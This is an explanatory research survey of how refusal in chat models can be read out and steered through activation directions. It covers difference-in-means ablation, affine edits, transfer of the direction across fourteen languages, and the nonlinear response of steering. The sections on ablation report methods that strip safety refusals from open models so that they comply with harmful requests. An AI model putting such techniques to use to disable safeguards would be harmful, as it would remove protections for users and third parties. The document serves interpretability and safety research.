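# Linear approximations of refusal and other safety behaviour in language models

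## Two ways to linearise a language model

A linear approximation replaces a complicated function with a simpler one that matches it at a chosen point and changes at a constant rate from there. Researchers who study why language models refuse harmful requests use two such approximations. The first assumes that a small change to the numbers a model computes while processing a text should shift its tendency to refuse by a proportionate amount. The second concerns the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and underlies a body of theory on how further training changes behaviour. The mathematics does not justify treating evidence for one approximation as evidence for the other, which is an easy mistake to make because both are called "linear".

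### From a prompt to a refusal

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector of several thousand numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts: attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron or MLP, a small network that works on each token position separately. Both parts add their output to what was already there. Leaving out some details such as normalisation, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write a layer as two additions:

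x′ = x + Attn(x and the vectors of earlier tokens)

x_next = x′ + MLP(x′)

The vector x at one layer and one token position is called an activation. Every layer adds to a running sum called the residual stream. The Bau Lab, an interpretability research group, traces this idea to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the final vector into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

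Developers then fine-tune chat models by training them further on a smaller, more specific set of examples. Part of this fine-tuning is safety training, which teaches the model to answer ordinary requests and decline harmful ones. A refusal is a reply that declines a request, often with a stock opening such as "I'm sorry". Because the opening tends to determine whether the rest of the reply refuses, a convenient score is the refusal log-odds. This is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of a refusing first token to that of a complying one, and it is zero when the two are equally likely.

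Safety training changes a model's weights. With the weights fixed, the prompt determines the activations, which the model recomputes for each text. A model with 7 billion weights may have only a few thousand numbers in any one activation, so a linear approximation in the weights has far more dimensions than one in the activations.

### Expanding in the activation, expanding in the weights

Write the refusal score as f(h, θ), where h is an activation at some layer and θ stands for all the weights. The standard way to approximate such a function near a known point is the first-order Taylor expansion: take the value at the point, then add the slope times the distance moved. For a function of one number,

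f(x₀ + Δ) ≈ f(x₀) + f′(x₀)Δ.

When the input and output are vectors, the slope becomes the Jacobian, a matrix of first derivatives with one row for each output component and one column for each input component. The expansion leaves out curvature, whose second-order effect grows with the square of the distance from the expansion point.

With two arguments there are two expansions. Holding the weights fixed gives

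f(h + Δh, θ) ≈ f(h, θ) + (∂f/∂h)·Δh,

and holding the input fixed gives

f(h, θ + Δθ) ≈ f(h, θ) + (∂f/∂θ)·Δθ.

The error of the upper line depends on how f curves as h changes, and the error of the lower line depends on how f curves as θ changes. These are separate second derivatives, and one can be zero when the other is not. In a real transformer, the prompt stays fixed during training, but h changes as the weights of earlier layers change. A full expansion in the weights therefore has to include their effect through h as well as their direct effect.

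Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2023), in *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks*, bound the error of the weight expansion by L‖θ − θ₀‖², where θ₀ is the starting point and L measures how fast the Jacobian changes as the weights move away from θ₀. A model can therefore be close to linear in its weights because the weights hardly move, the Jacobian hardly changes, or both.

Strictly, a Taylor expansion of this kind is an affine function, meaning a linear function plus a constant. The difference matters in practice for refusal. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, point out that in a purely linear account the zero vector represents the absence of a behaviour, though typical activations often lie far from zero. They instead measure an activation v along a direction r from a reference point v₀, which gives the coordinate r·(v − v₀)/‖r‖². In one recurrent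 network, removing the component along r made the model produce nonsense when the component was measured from zero, but left its text coherent when it was measured from v₀. This coordinate is an affine function of the activation, but it does not follow that the probability of refusal is one too, despite the paper's title.

### Four claims about refusal

Four statements tend to run together in discussions of refusal and linearity:

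- Readout: a linear classifier can tell from an activation whether the model will refuse.
- Control: moving the activation along one direction changes whether the model refuses.
- Proportional response: the refusal score changes in proportion to how far the activation moves.
- Proportional training: the refusal score changes in proportion to how far training moves the weights.

Readout and control belong to the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found 447 new papers using the term in 2025. In the strong form, every feature has its direction, but there are counterexamples, such as models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak form, in which some features have one, is hard to refute because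 a defender can always exclude a feature that doesn't fit. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, had already separated three meanings of "linear representation": word pairs such as king and queen differ along a shared direction, a linear probe can measure a concept, and adding a vector can change it. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) also treats the hypothesis as a family of claims. All these versions concern representations inside a trained model, not what happens when its weights change.

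Readout is the easiest of the four to test and the weakest. A linear classifier, or probe, computes a weighted sum of the activation's entries, adds a constant and checks the sign. Its accuracy can depend on how the researcher defines the categories. Lee and colleagues recount that, in a model trained on the board game Othello, linear probes distinguished black stones from white with only 62–75% accuracy but reached 99% when the categories were "mine" and "yours". A probe can also succeed on information the model never uses. Suppose two entries of an activation are equal on every prompt, but later layers read only the first. A probe trained on the second entry could predict refusal perfectly, even though changing that entry would not affect the model's output.

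Showing that a direction controls a behaviour requires intervening on it. Arditi and colleagues did this for refusal in 2024 and reported that a single direction governs it in 13 open chat models. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, later found geometrically distinct directions for different kinds of refusal, though steering along any of them has nearly the same effect on how much the model refuses. A successful intervention on one direction therefore does not show that it is the only one.

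It also leaves open the shape of the response. A model that refused whenever a coordinate passed some threshold would satisfy control without showing a proportional response. Park and colleagues prove, under their definitions, that adding more of a concept's vector keeps raising the probability of that concept relative to its opposite, which is weaker than raising it at a constant rate. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) showed that as the added vector grows in a simplified model, the probability of the target concept follows an S-shaped curve, while the probabilities of most individual tokens rise to a peak and then fall. They checked their predictions on eleven language models. The fitted dose–response curves in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) are also inconsistent with a proportional, linear response.

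Proportional response does hold exactly in one place. The softmax makes the probability of a token y proportional to exp(λ·γ(y)), where λ is the final vector and γ(y) the token's own vector in the unembedding matrix. Divide the probability of a refusing token by that of a complying one, take the logarithm, and what remains is

λ·(γ(refuse) − γ(comply)),

which is linear in λ. Anyone hoping to extend this to earlier layers on the ground that the residual stream is a sum will be disappointed. As the note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* explains, a vector added at one layer alters the input of every later layer, and those layers respond through nonlinear MLPs and normalisation steps. The contributions still add up at the end, but they are no longer the same contributions. Whether an early push has a roughly proportional effect is then an empirical matter, which the architecture does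 not settle.

Proportional training is defined more precisely than the other claims. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2023), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, require that the first-order expansion in the weights predict the change in output at each training step, and that the gradient of the output with respect to the weights stay approximately what it was before training. Training that meets both conditions is in the kernel regime, named after the neural tangent kernel, which is built from these gradients. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, note that a smooth model and its linearisation always stay close at the beginning of training, and they call it "the less expected situation" when the two stay close until the end. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, proved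 that very wide networks stay close to their linearisations throughout training, with exact agreement only at infinite width.

### A function that is linear in one argument

A toy model is enough to show that readout, control and proportional response can all hold perfectly while proportional training fails. Let the activation and the weight each be a single number, let the score be

f(h, θ) = θ²h,

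and let a positive score mean refusal. Start at θ = 1 and h = 2, where the score is 2.

With the weight fixed at 1, the score equals h. The sign of h indicates without error whether the model refuses, so readout holds. Changing h from 2 to −1 turns refusal into compliance, so control holds. Any change in h changes the score by the same amount, so proportional response holds too.

We can instead hold h at 2 and change the weight θ. The slope with respect to θ is 2θh, which is 4 at the starting point, so the first-order prediction after a change of Δ is 2 + 4Δ. The true value is 2(1 + Δ)², or 2 + 4Δ + 2Δ².

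| Change in θ | True score | First-order score | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.42 | 2.4 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 8 | 6 | 2 |

A step ten times as long makes the error a hundred times as large. The error is more serious for downward steps, because for any change below −0.5 the first-order score is negative, which wrongly implies that the model has stopped refusing. The true score is twice a square, so it never falls below zero, and no change to this weight can stop the model from refusing.

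The same function shows why Malladi and colleagues need both of their conditions. If we move θ from 1 to 2 in ten steps of 0.1 and recompute the slope before each step, the predicted changes add up to 5.8, against a true change of 6. If we keep the original slope of 4 throughout, they add up to only 4. Every step is close to linear, but the fixed slope gives a poor total because the true slope has doubled by the end. A training run can leave the kernel regime in the same way, even when each step is tiny and close to linear.

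Training also changes how the score responds to the activation h. Adding 1 to h adds 1 to the score at θ = 1 and 4 at θ = 2. The response to h is linear both before and after training, but the slope differs, so a measurement of how strongly a direction drives refusal in one version of a model may not hold for the next.

The square represents a common feature of layered networks, where a signal that passes through two layers in turn is multiplied by the weights of both. If the score is θ₁θ₂h and both weights start at 1, raising each by 1 again gives a score of 8, compared with a first-order prediction of 6. The error grows with depth. In a chain of 32 such layers, raising every weight by just 0.1 lifts the score from 2 to about 42, while the first-order prediction is 8.4. Residual connections and normalisation keep real transformers from compounding so simply, so the toy model cannot be used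 to estimate how nonlinear they are in their weights. It shows only that a score can be linear in h without being linear in the weights.

The inference also fails in the opposite direction. Misiakiewicz and Montanari's linearisation of a network with one hidden layer is linear in the change in the weights but still passes the input through the network's nonlinear function. A numerical example is f = θh², again at θ = 1 and h = 2. Raising θ by 1 takes the score from 4 to 8, exactly as the first-order expansion predicts. Raising h by 1 instead takes the score to 9, while the expansion predicts 8.

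### What "approximately" has to specify

No real model is exactly linear in either sense, so claims about refusal are hedged. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), for instance, states the weak hypothesis as the claim that some features are "approximately encoded as linear directions". The survey by Lee and colleagues argues that such a claim has a definite meaning only if it specifies the model, the location inside it, the feature and the data. A claim about a first-order approximation also needs to specify the size of the change.

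Whether a model's response looks linear can depend on whether the output is measured in log-odds or as a probability. Suppose the next token can only be a refusing one or a complying one. Raising the log-odds of refusal from −4 to −3 raises its probability from 1.8% to 4.7%, while raising them from 0 to 1 raises it from 50% to 73%. The quality of a linear fit can also depend on which safety-related output is chosen. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of multilingual safety, Zhao and colleagues showed in 2025 that a model's representation of a request as harmful has a separate direction from the one for refusing it. A good linear fit to harmfulness could therefore be a poor fit to refusal.

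The proofs of linear structure that Lee and colleagues review apply only to the final layer, whereas probes and steering usually work best in the middle layers. In one 28-layer model, results for refusal and five other behaviours peaked at layer 15. The proofs therefore do not support claims about a refusal direction in the middle layers.

A result that holds on one set of inputs can fail on another. Early word vectors solved 75% of the analogies in one test but under 30% in a larger one. Results on refusal can also depend on the choice of model. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) reports that one direction separates refusal from general ability less cleanly in reasoning models than in ordinary chat models.

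Finally, a claim of linearity means little without the size of the change, because any smooth function is close to linear over a short enough distance. For activations, a natural unit is the difference between the average activation on harmful prompts and the average on harmless ones. For weights, it is the distance the fine-tuning run moves them. The size of the error also depends on what it is compared with. In the toy model, a weight change of 0.1 leaves an error of 0.02, which is 0.8% of the final score but nearly 5% of the change in score. The percentage of the change is a better measure, because even a prediction of no change would miss the final score by only 17%.

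## Testing whether one direction controls refusal

Much of the work on linear refusal since 2024 either reuses the method of Arditi and colleagues or disputes their conclusion. The team used existing tools, and the preview they posted about two months before the paper, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* (2024), credits several earlier attempts. In 2023, Zou and colleagues had added a harmfulness direction to the model Vicuna 13B, raising its refusals of harmless prompts by 8 percentage points. Rimsky and colleagues had steered a model's multiple-choice answers towards or away from refusal, but could not stop it from refusing in free text.

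The team first looked for a refusal circuit, the specific neurons and attention heads that produce refusals. They found a rough outline of one but learned little from it, so they turned to directions in the residual stream. They hypothesized that many different harmful requests all produce one intermediate feature, which then causes the model to refuse. If so, erasing the feature should block refusal, and inserting it should cause refusal.

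### From two averages to one direction

Chat models wrap each instruction in a template, so a few fixed tokens stand between the end of the instruction and the start of the reply. At these post-instruction tokens the model has read the whole request but has not yet begun to answer. Arditi and colleagues recorded activations there for 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts. For each layer and each post-instruction position, they averaged the harmful activations to get a vector μ and the harmless ones to get a vector ν. The difference in means is

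r = μ − ν.

The vector r points from the typical harmless activation to the typical harmful one, and its length is the distance between them. Dividing r by its length gives a unit vector, r̂, with the same direction.

The subtraction cancels whatever the two sets of prompts have in common on average, such as the effect of the template. It keeps every average difference between them, including any unrelated to refusal. The harmful prompts came from four collections of harmful requests and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a general dataset of instructions, so r may also reflect differences in topic and phrasing. In the preview, the team made no claim about what the direction represents and said it might be "harm", "danger" or something with no human interpretation.

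Harm and refusal are especially hard to separate. If a model refuses every harmful prompt and answers every harmless one, sorting the prompts by harmfulness gives the same two groups as sorting them by the model's response, and therefore the same vector. Adding more prompts of the same kind would not separate the two. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) sorts prompts by response rather than harmfulness, and subtracts the average activation on prompts the model did not refuse from the average on prompts it refused.

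Each combination of layer and position gives one candidate vector, so a model with 32 layers and five post-instruction tokens, such as Llama 3.1 8B, has 160 candidates. To choose one, Arditi and colleagues used separate validation sets of 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts. They looked for a vector that reduced refusal of harmful prompts when removed and increased refusal of harmless prompts when added, while otherwise changing the model's behaviour as little as possible. In this step, they measured refusal by the refusal log-odds.

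They also used the log-odds to filter prompts, dropping harmful ones the model was already likely to answer and harmless ones it was likely to refuse. This makes the contrast cleaner but removes borderline requests, so the experiment is less informative about how models handle them.

### Removing the direction and adding it

Directional ablation replaces each activation x with

x′ = x − (r̂·x)r̂.

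The dot product r̂·x measures how far the activation extends along r̂, and the subtraction removes that component while leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. Arditi and colleagues did this at every token position and in every layer, both before and after the attention step. If they had removed the component only once, a later layer could have added it back. If a model still refused after this intervention, its refusals would not depend on the direction.

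Activation addition is simpler:

x′ = x + r.

The team added r at every token position, but only at the layer from which they had extracted it. At the token position from which they had extracted r, this moves the average harmless activation to the average harmful one, because ν + r = μ.

They tested both interventions on 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. For safety training, the Qwen and Yi developers had fine-tuned their models on example responses, while Google (Gemma) and Meta (Llama) had used preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one response over another. They tested ablation on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a benchmark whose ten categories include fraud and malware, and addition on 100 harmless requests from Alpaca. The models used greedy decoding, which always chooses the most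 probable next token, so random sampling could not account for a difference between two replies.

The team counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". By this measure, an intervention that made the model write gibberish would look like it had made the model comply. For the harmful prompts, the team therefore also used Llama Guard 2, a model trained to detect harmful content, to classify each reply as safe or unsafe. If a model can no longer refuse but can still write coherently, both the refusal score and the safety score should fall.

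In Llama 3 8B, ablating the direction r reduced the share of harmful requests that the model refused, as measured by matching refusal phrases, from 95% to 1%. The share of safe replies fell from 97% to 15%. At least 14 of the 100 replies therefore contained neither a refusal phrase nor harmful content, so phrase matching alone somewhat overstates the effect. Ablation also lowered refusal in the other models, which had previously refused nearly all the harmful requests. Adding r made the models refuse harmless requests that they normally answer.

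The validation log-odds differed between models. After ablation, the average log-odds of refusing a harmful prompt ranged from −4.2, a refusal probability of about 1.5%, to −14.4. The filtering had kept only harmful prompts that the model was inclined to refuse, so these averages started at zero or above and fell by at least 4.2 in every model. After addition, the average on harmless prompts ranged from 0.13 to 7.7, or probabilities of about 53% to 99.95%. In one model, the added vector therefore made refusal only slightly more likely than not, even though the selection procedure had favoured vectors that induce refusal.

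### Causal influence without a slope

Only the activations change, while the prompt and weights stay the same, so the intervention must have caused the change in the replies. The team also tested the chosen vector on prompts that were not used to select it, so it is unlikely to have worked only on the 64 validation prompts.

Because each direction was chosen as the most effective of many candidates, the results show that each model has at least one layer and position where the difference in means strongly influences refusal, but not that an arbitrary layer would work. The preview provides better evidence than the final paper that ablating and adding the direction act on the same feature. For the preview, the team selected directions only for how well ablation suppressed refusal, and adding those same directions still caused refusal. In the final paper, the selection took both effects into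 account.

Arditi and colleagues describe the direction as "both necessary and sufficient" for refusal. This is reasonable if it means that ablating the direction prevents most refusals and adding it causes them, but too strong if it means that no other direction could do the same. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports cones of such directions with up to five dimensions.

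Some of the replies suggest that the direction has at least as much to do with harm as with refusal. With the direction added, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous. In the preview, the same model refused to name five books on machine learning, saying that the subject lends itself to malicious use. The model would give replies like these if the direction made it treat any request as harmful and therefore refuse. However, the team picked the examples by hand, so these replies do not settle the question.

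The experiments also leave proportional response untested, because each intervention compares the unmodified model with one modified version and skips the strengths in between.

We cannot treat ablation, no intervention and addition as three points on one curve, because the team ablated on harmful prompts and added on harmless ones, and the two interventions move activations by different distances. Addition also changes the activations at only one layer, whereas ablation in a 32-layer model changes each token's activation at 64 points, and each change alters the input to the next layer. A first-order expansion around a single activation describes the effect of one small change to it, so we cannot read the result of an ablation as a slope multiplied by a distance. For the same reason, the success of ablation is not evidence that the layers in between respond linearly. The experiments also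 use finished models, so they do not show how training produced the direction.

### Why zero is the wrong baseline

Ablation and addition also differ in where they leave the activation. Addition moves the average harmless activation to the harmful average, a location that the model reaches on ordinary prompts. Ablation sets the component along r̂ to zero, and nothing guarantees that zero is typical of harmless prompts, or of any prompts at all. The affine correction by Marshall and colleagues addresses this problem. After removing the component, they put back the amount found in the average harmless activation, and then add a chosen multiple α of r:

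v′ = v − (r̂·v)r̂ + (r̂·ν)r̂ + αr.

They derived this formula from two requirements. At α = 0, the average edited activation should have the same component along r̂ as the harmless average, and at α = 1 it should have the same component as the harmful average. These requirements also fix the length of r, so r must be exactly μ − ν.

Suppose activations have only two entries. The average activation is (8, 2) on harmless prompts and (12, 2) on harmful prompts, so r = (4, 0) and r̂ = (1, 0). One harmful prompt has activation (13, 5), and one harmless prompt has activation (7, 1).

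| Intervention | Harmful prompt | Harmless prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | (13, 5) | (7, 1) |
| Directional ablation | (0, 5) | (0, 1) |
| Activation addition | (17, 5) | (11, 1) |
| Affine edit, α = 0 | (8, 5) | (8, 1) |
| Affine edit, α = 1 | (12, 5) | (12, 1) |

Ablation moves the harmful activation by 13 units, although the two averages are only 4 apart. It sets the first entry to 0, which is (0 − 8)/4 = −2 on the α scale. The edited activation is therefore past the harmless average by twice the distance between the averages, where the model may never have operated. The affine edit moves the same activation by 5 units, to the harmless average along r̂.

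Ablation can also err in the other direction, toward more refusal. If the harmless average had a first entry of −8 and the harmful average −4, r would still be (4, 0), but ablation would set the first entry to 0, which corresponds to α = 2 and is past the harmful average. If the harmless average were near zero along r̂, ablation and the affine edit at α = 0 would give almost the same result. How well ablation works can therefore depend on where a model's activations lie.

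The recurrent network in which ablation produced nonsense fits this account. Marshall and colleagues inspected its activations and found that ablation was too strong an intervention there, unlike in Llama 2.

The table also shows why plain addition gives less control. The two prompts' first entries differ by 6 both before and after the addition, so the same added vector can leave one prompt on the refusing side and the other on the complying side. The affine edit gives both prompts the same first entry. Marshall and colleagues call a method standardised if the steering parameter determines the behaviour whatever the prompt. In its preview, Arditi's team had already induced refusal by setting the component to its average on harmful prompts, which amounts to the affine edit at α = 1. To remove refusal, the team set the component to zero instead of to an average.

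Marshall and colleagues tested ten open models on harmful prompts from AdvBench and harmless prompts from Alpaca. Llama 3 70B judged whether each reply was a refusal. They applied the affine edit to every token at one layer near the middle of each model. This avoids one difficulty in comparing ablation with addition, because the same operation in the same place can both raise and lower refusal. However, they chose the layer by inspecting the output, and they report that a poor choice had no effect or produced nonsense, so these results also depend on how the layer was selected.

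The affine edit brought refusal rates for harmful and harmless prompts closer together than addition did, but a gap remained. In Llama 3 8B, the two rates nearly coincided at α = −0.5 and α = 1.5, somewhat outside the derivation's values of 0 and 1. After the edit, every activation at the edited layer has the same component along r̂, so any remaining difference between harmful and harmless prompts must come from the perpendicular part, which the edit does not change. Refusal in this model therefore depends on more than the component along r̂, even if a large enough change to that component can override the other influences.

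Marshall and colleagues suggest that their estimate of the direction may be flawed or that removing a single direction may not erase all the relevant information. They tried LEACE, which erases linearly available information more thoroughly, but it did not improve the results and often made them worse. In some of the ten models, no method they tried fully controlled refusal.

### One direction across fourteen languages

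These experiments all used English prompts. If the direction reflected English phrasing, it should lose its effect when the same requests appear in another language. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* by translating Arditi's prompts into 13 other languages. They kept the sample sizes of 128 training and 32 validation prompts and evaluated 572 harmful prompts per language. They translated the replies back into English and scored them with WildGuard, a model that classifies replies as refusing or complying.

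Without any intervention, the models' compliance with harmful requests varied widely between languages. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.9% of the requests in English, 3.5% in German, 29% in Korean and 83% in Yoruba. Ablating the direction extracted from English prompts increased compliance in every language and every model. Directions extracted from German, Chinese or Thai prompts worked about as well, raising compliance to around 90% or more in every language where the models normally refuse.

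The reverse intervention also transferred to other languages. In Gemma 2 9B, adding the English direction while the model processed harmful prompts reduced compliance to zero in most languages, and from 58% to 28% in Yoruba. Arditi and colleagues had instead induced refusals of harmless requests.

The directions from different languages were also close to parallel, which explains why one can replace another. English phrasing is therefore unlikely to explain the original result. However, the prompts in every language are translations of the same requests, so any difference in subject matter between the harmful and harmless sets is present in all 14 languages and could still explain the result.

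Vectors that Wang and colleagues extracted from Yoruba prompts transferred poorly, unlike those from other languages. The exception was Gemma 2 9B, which refuses more often in Yoruba than the other models do. One explanation is that the difference in means captures refusal only if the model refuses enough of the harmful prompts, which would suggest that the direction reflects more than a request's harmful content. But the vectors may also be weak because the models understand Yoruba less well and fail to recognise the harm.

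If the direction is nearly the same in every language, something else must explain why models refuse more often in some languages than in others. Wang and colleagues propose that harmful and harmless prompts are closer together in other languages than in English. They measured this with the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when two groups form tight, well-separated clusters. In Llama 3.1 8B it was 0.50 for English, 0.22 for German and 0.32 for Yoruba. These scores don't fit the explanation well, because the score is higher for Yoruba than for German, yet the model complies with 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba and only 3.5% in German. Wang and colleagues attribute the Yoruba score to harmful prompts that cluster tightly but not far from the harmless ones. The silhouette score alone therefore does not predict how often a model will refuse.

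Wang and colleagues also compared harmful prompts only with each other, subtracting a model's average activation on those it had refused from its average on those it had answered. Moving activations on the answered prompts backward along this vector reduced compliance from 100% to 25% or less in each of the six languages and three models they report. Moving activations on the refused prompts forward along it was less reliable, turning between 20% and 38% of refusals into compliance in Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B.

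Every prompt in this comparison was harmful, so the vector cannot simply encode the difference between requests that people would label harmful and harmless. It may still encode the model's estimate of how harmful a request is. Activations on the harmful prompts that the model answered lay between those on the refused harmful prompts and those on the harmless prompts, as expected if the model represented the answered requests as only partly harmful.

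## From an activation to a written refusal

Researchers intervene on activations but usually judge the result by the model's replies. Several steps lie between the two, and most of them are nonlinear. These steps may make the refusal rate jump or level off as steering gets stronger, even if the model's underlying score for refusal is linear.

### From the last layer to the next token

The last layer leaves a raw activation x at the final token position, which a normalisation step then rescales. In a common version, RMSNorm, the result is

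n = g ⊙ x · √d / ‖x‖,

where d is the number of entries, ‖x‖ is the length of x, and ⊙ multiplies each entry by its own learned factor in g. This n is the final vector in the earlier formula for the refusal log-odds. With w for a token's row in the unembedding matrix, the formula becomes

log(p_refuse / p_comply) = (w_refuse − w_comply)·n.

The refusal log-odds are therefore exactly linear in the normalised activation n. This follows from the architecture and would hold in a model with no safety training, so it is not evidence about how a model represents refusal.

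The result is exact only when comparing one refusing token with one complying token. Wang and colleagues, like Arditi's team, compare a set of refusing tokens, such as "Sorry" and "I", with every other token in the vocabulary. This comparison uses the logarithm of a sum of exponentials for each set, which is a curved function. Its slope is the average of the individual tokens' slopes, weighted by their probabilities, so it changes whenever probability moves from one token in the set to another. The curvature is negligible if one token has nearly all the probability in each set.

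### How normalisation limits the effect of steering

Suppose we add α times a vector v to the raw activation x. Write u for w_refuse − w_comply with each entry multiplied by its factor in g. The log-odds become

s(α) = √d · u·(x + αv) / ‖x + αv‖.

For small α, the denominator hardly changes, so the response is nearly linear in α. For large α, the numerator and the denominator both grow in proportion to α, so the ratio approaches √d · u·v/‖v‖. This limit does not depend on x, so it is the same for every prompt.

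For example, suppose activations have two entries, x = (−3, 4) and v = (1, 0), and the log-odds equal five times an activation's first entry divided by its length.

| α | Raw activation | Refusal log-odds | Refusal probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (−3, 4) | −3 | 4.7% |
| 3 | (0, 4) | 0 | 50% |
| 6 | (3, 4) | 3 | 95.3% |
| 13 | (10, 4) | 4.64 | 99.0% |
| 23 | (20, 4) | 4.90 | 99.3% |

The first six units of steering raise the log-odds by 6, and the next seventeen raise them by only 1.9. No amount of steering can raise them above 5.

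Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove a similar result for steering at an earlier layer. The later attention and MLP blocks also normalise their inputs, so what they add to the residual stream stays bounded as αv grows, and the logits eventually depend only on v. This limit may not favour refusal. In some of their experiments on other concepts, strong steering made punctuation marks the most probable tokens.

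Normalisation also means that a steering strength can be interpreted only relative to the typical length of an activation. Joad and colleagues scaled their refusal directions to length 1 and needed a strength of 100 for Gemma 2 9B but only 2.5 for Llama 3 8B. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), a study of sycophancy, tested strengths ten times as large on Gemma as on Qwen because Qwen's activations are shorter.

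### A linear score that looks like a switch

Suppose that the log-odds of refusal start at −3 and rise linearly by 0.5 per unit of steering, and that the only possible tokens are a refusing one and a complying one. The probability of refusal still follows an S-shaped curve, and the decoding method can make that curve steeper. Sampling at a temperature T divides the log-odds by T, so a temperature below 1 makes the likelier token even more likely, and greedy decoding always picks it.

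| Steering | Log-odds | Refusals at temperature 1 | Refusals at temperature 0.6 | Refusals with greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 4.7% | 0.7% | 0% |
| 4 | −1 | 26.9% | 15.9% | 0% |
| 6 | 0 | 50% | 50% | tie |
| 8 | 1 | 73.1% | 84.1% | 100% |
| 12 | 3 | 95.3% | 99.3% | 100% |

With greedy decoding, a perfectly linear score makes the model's behaviour switch completely at six units. A sharp change in behaviour is therefore not evidence for or against a linear score. To test linearity, researchers need to record the probabilities and convert them back to log-odds. They cannot do this from greedy replies to a single prompt, because those give refusal rates of only 0% or 100%, which correspond to infinite log-odds.

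Averaging over many prompts smooths the switch, but the shape of the resulting curve depends on the choice of prompts. If the starting log-odds of different prompts ranged from −4 to −2, with the same slope of 0.5, greedy decoding would switch them to refusal at strengths between 4 and 8, and the overall refusal rate would climb gradually over that range.

The S-shaped curves that Taimeskhanov and colleagues derived arise in the same way. Every logit in their simplified model is linear in the steering strength, so the softmax alone produces the S-shape. We would expect to find such curves in real models if the logits were roughly linear, but saturation by normalisation could also flatten the top of the curve.

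### Measured response curves

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, avoided the softmax by measuring logits directly. They tested Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat on 40 mostly multiple-choice datasets about traits such as a preference for immediate rewards. For each dataset they added the difference in means, multiplied in turn by seven values from −1.5 to 1.5, and recorded the logit of the answer that showed the trait minus the logit of the other answer. They fitted a straight line to the averages and called its slope the steerability. A line can be fitted to any seven points, so a high slope shows that steering works but not that the response is proportional.

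*Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026), a more recent study of the same Llama model, suggests that the proportional range can be narrower than that. The researchers looked for the interval in which each steering vector works best. For a trait they call "power", the average logit difference was nearly flat below a multiplier of about −0.6, rose to a peak near 0.5 and then fell. The useful range was therefore about 1.1 times the distance between the two average activations. A line fitted from −1.5 to 1.5 would have averaged the rising part with the flat and falling parts.

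Both normalisation and the layers after the intervention can explain this peak. With normalisation, s(α) may rise and then fall when v and u point in different directions. The softmax cannot explain the peak, because the measurement uses logits. The method also gives little evidence of how straight the rising part is, because it favours intervals with a steep average slope whose endpoints lie near the lowest and highest scores, and does not check the points in between.

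The published curves for refusal mostly show refusal rates. Joad and colleagues steered along 11 directions on 200 prompts, at strengths from weak to nearly saturated. Refusals of harmful and harmless requests rose together and then levelled off. The rise was slightly more gradual for directions taken from refusals unrelated to safety, such as replies to incomplete questions. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) also found that steering generally increased refusal, most strongly in Llama, moderately in Qwen and least in Gemma. None of these rates gives the slope of the log-odds, for the reasons above.

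Steering can also make the text worse, which limits how strongly a model can be steered. Taimeskhanov and colleagues measured how well steered models predicted a million tokens of ordinary text. At strengths near zero, the loss in accuracy grew with the square of the steering strength, and at high strengths it levelled off. Halving a small strength would therefore halve its effect on a linear score but cut the loss in accuracy to a quarter.

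At high strengths, the damage can also distort the measurement of refusal. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) compared a classifier that searches for stock refusal phrases with an independent judge on 160 replies, half of them refusals, at strengths from 0 to 20. The two agreed on 78% of all replies, but on only 60% at strength 10 and 50% at strength 20, where the model's text collapsed into repetition. A classifier that never reported a refusal would also score 50% on a balanced sample. A refusal curve based on stock phrases could therefore fall at high strengths simply because the classifier had stopped working.

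### Why the slope differs between prompts

An average curve can hide large differences between prompts. Tan and colleagues fitted a slope to each prompt separately and found a wide spread in every dataset. In several datasets, almost half the slopes were negative, meaning that the vector pushed the model away from the intended trait on those prompts. Part of the spread depended on whether the intended answer was "A" or "B", or "Yes" or "No", even though the team had balanced these labels when extracting the vectors.

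Normalisation alone can reverse the sign of a slope. Suppose the log-odds are still five times the first entry divided by the length, but the steering vector is v = (1, 1). Steering moves an activation of (−4, 1) to (−3, 2), which raises its log-odds from −4.85 to −4.16. It moves an activation of (4, 1) to (5, 2), which lowers its log-odds from 4.85 to 4.64. The dependence of Tan's results on answer labels suggests that normalisation is not their main explanation, but the example shows that a prompt can have a negative slope even if the model does not represent the trait differently for that prompt.

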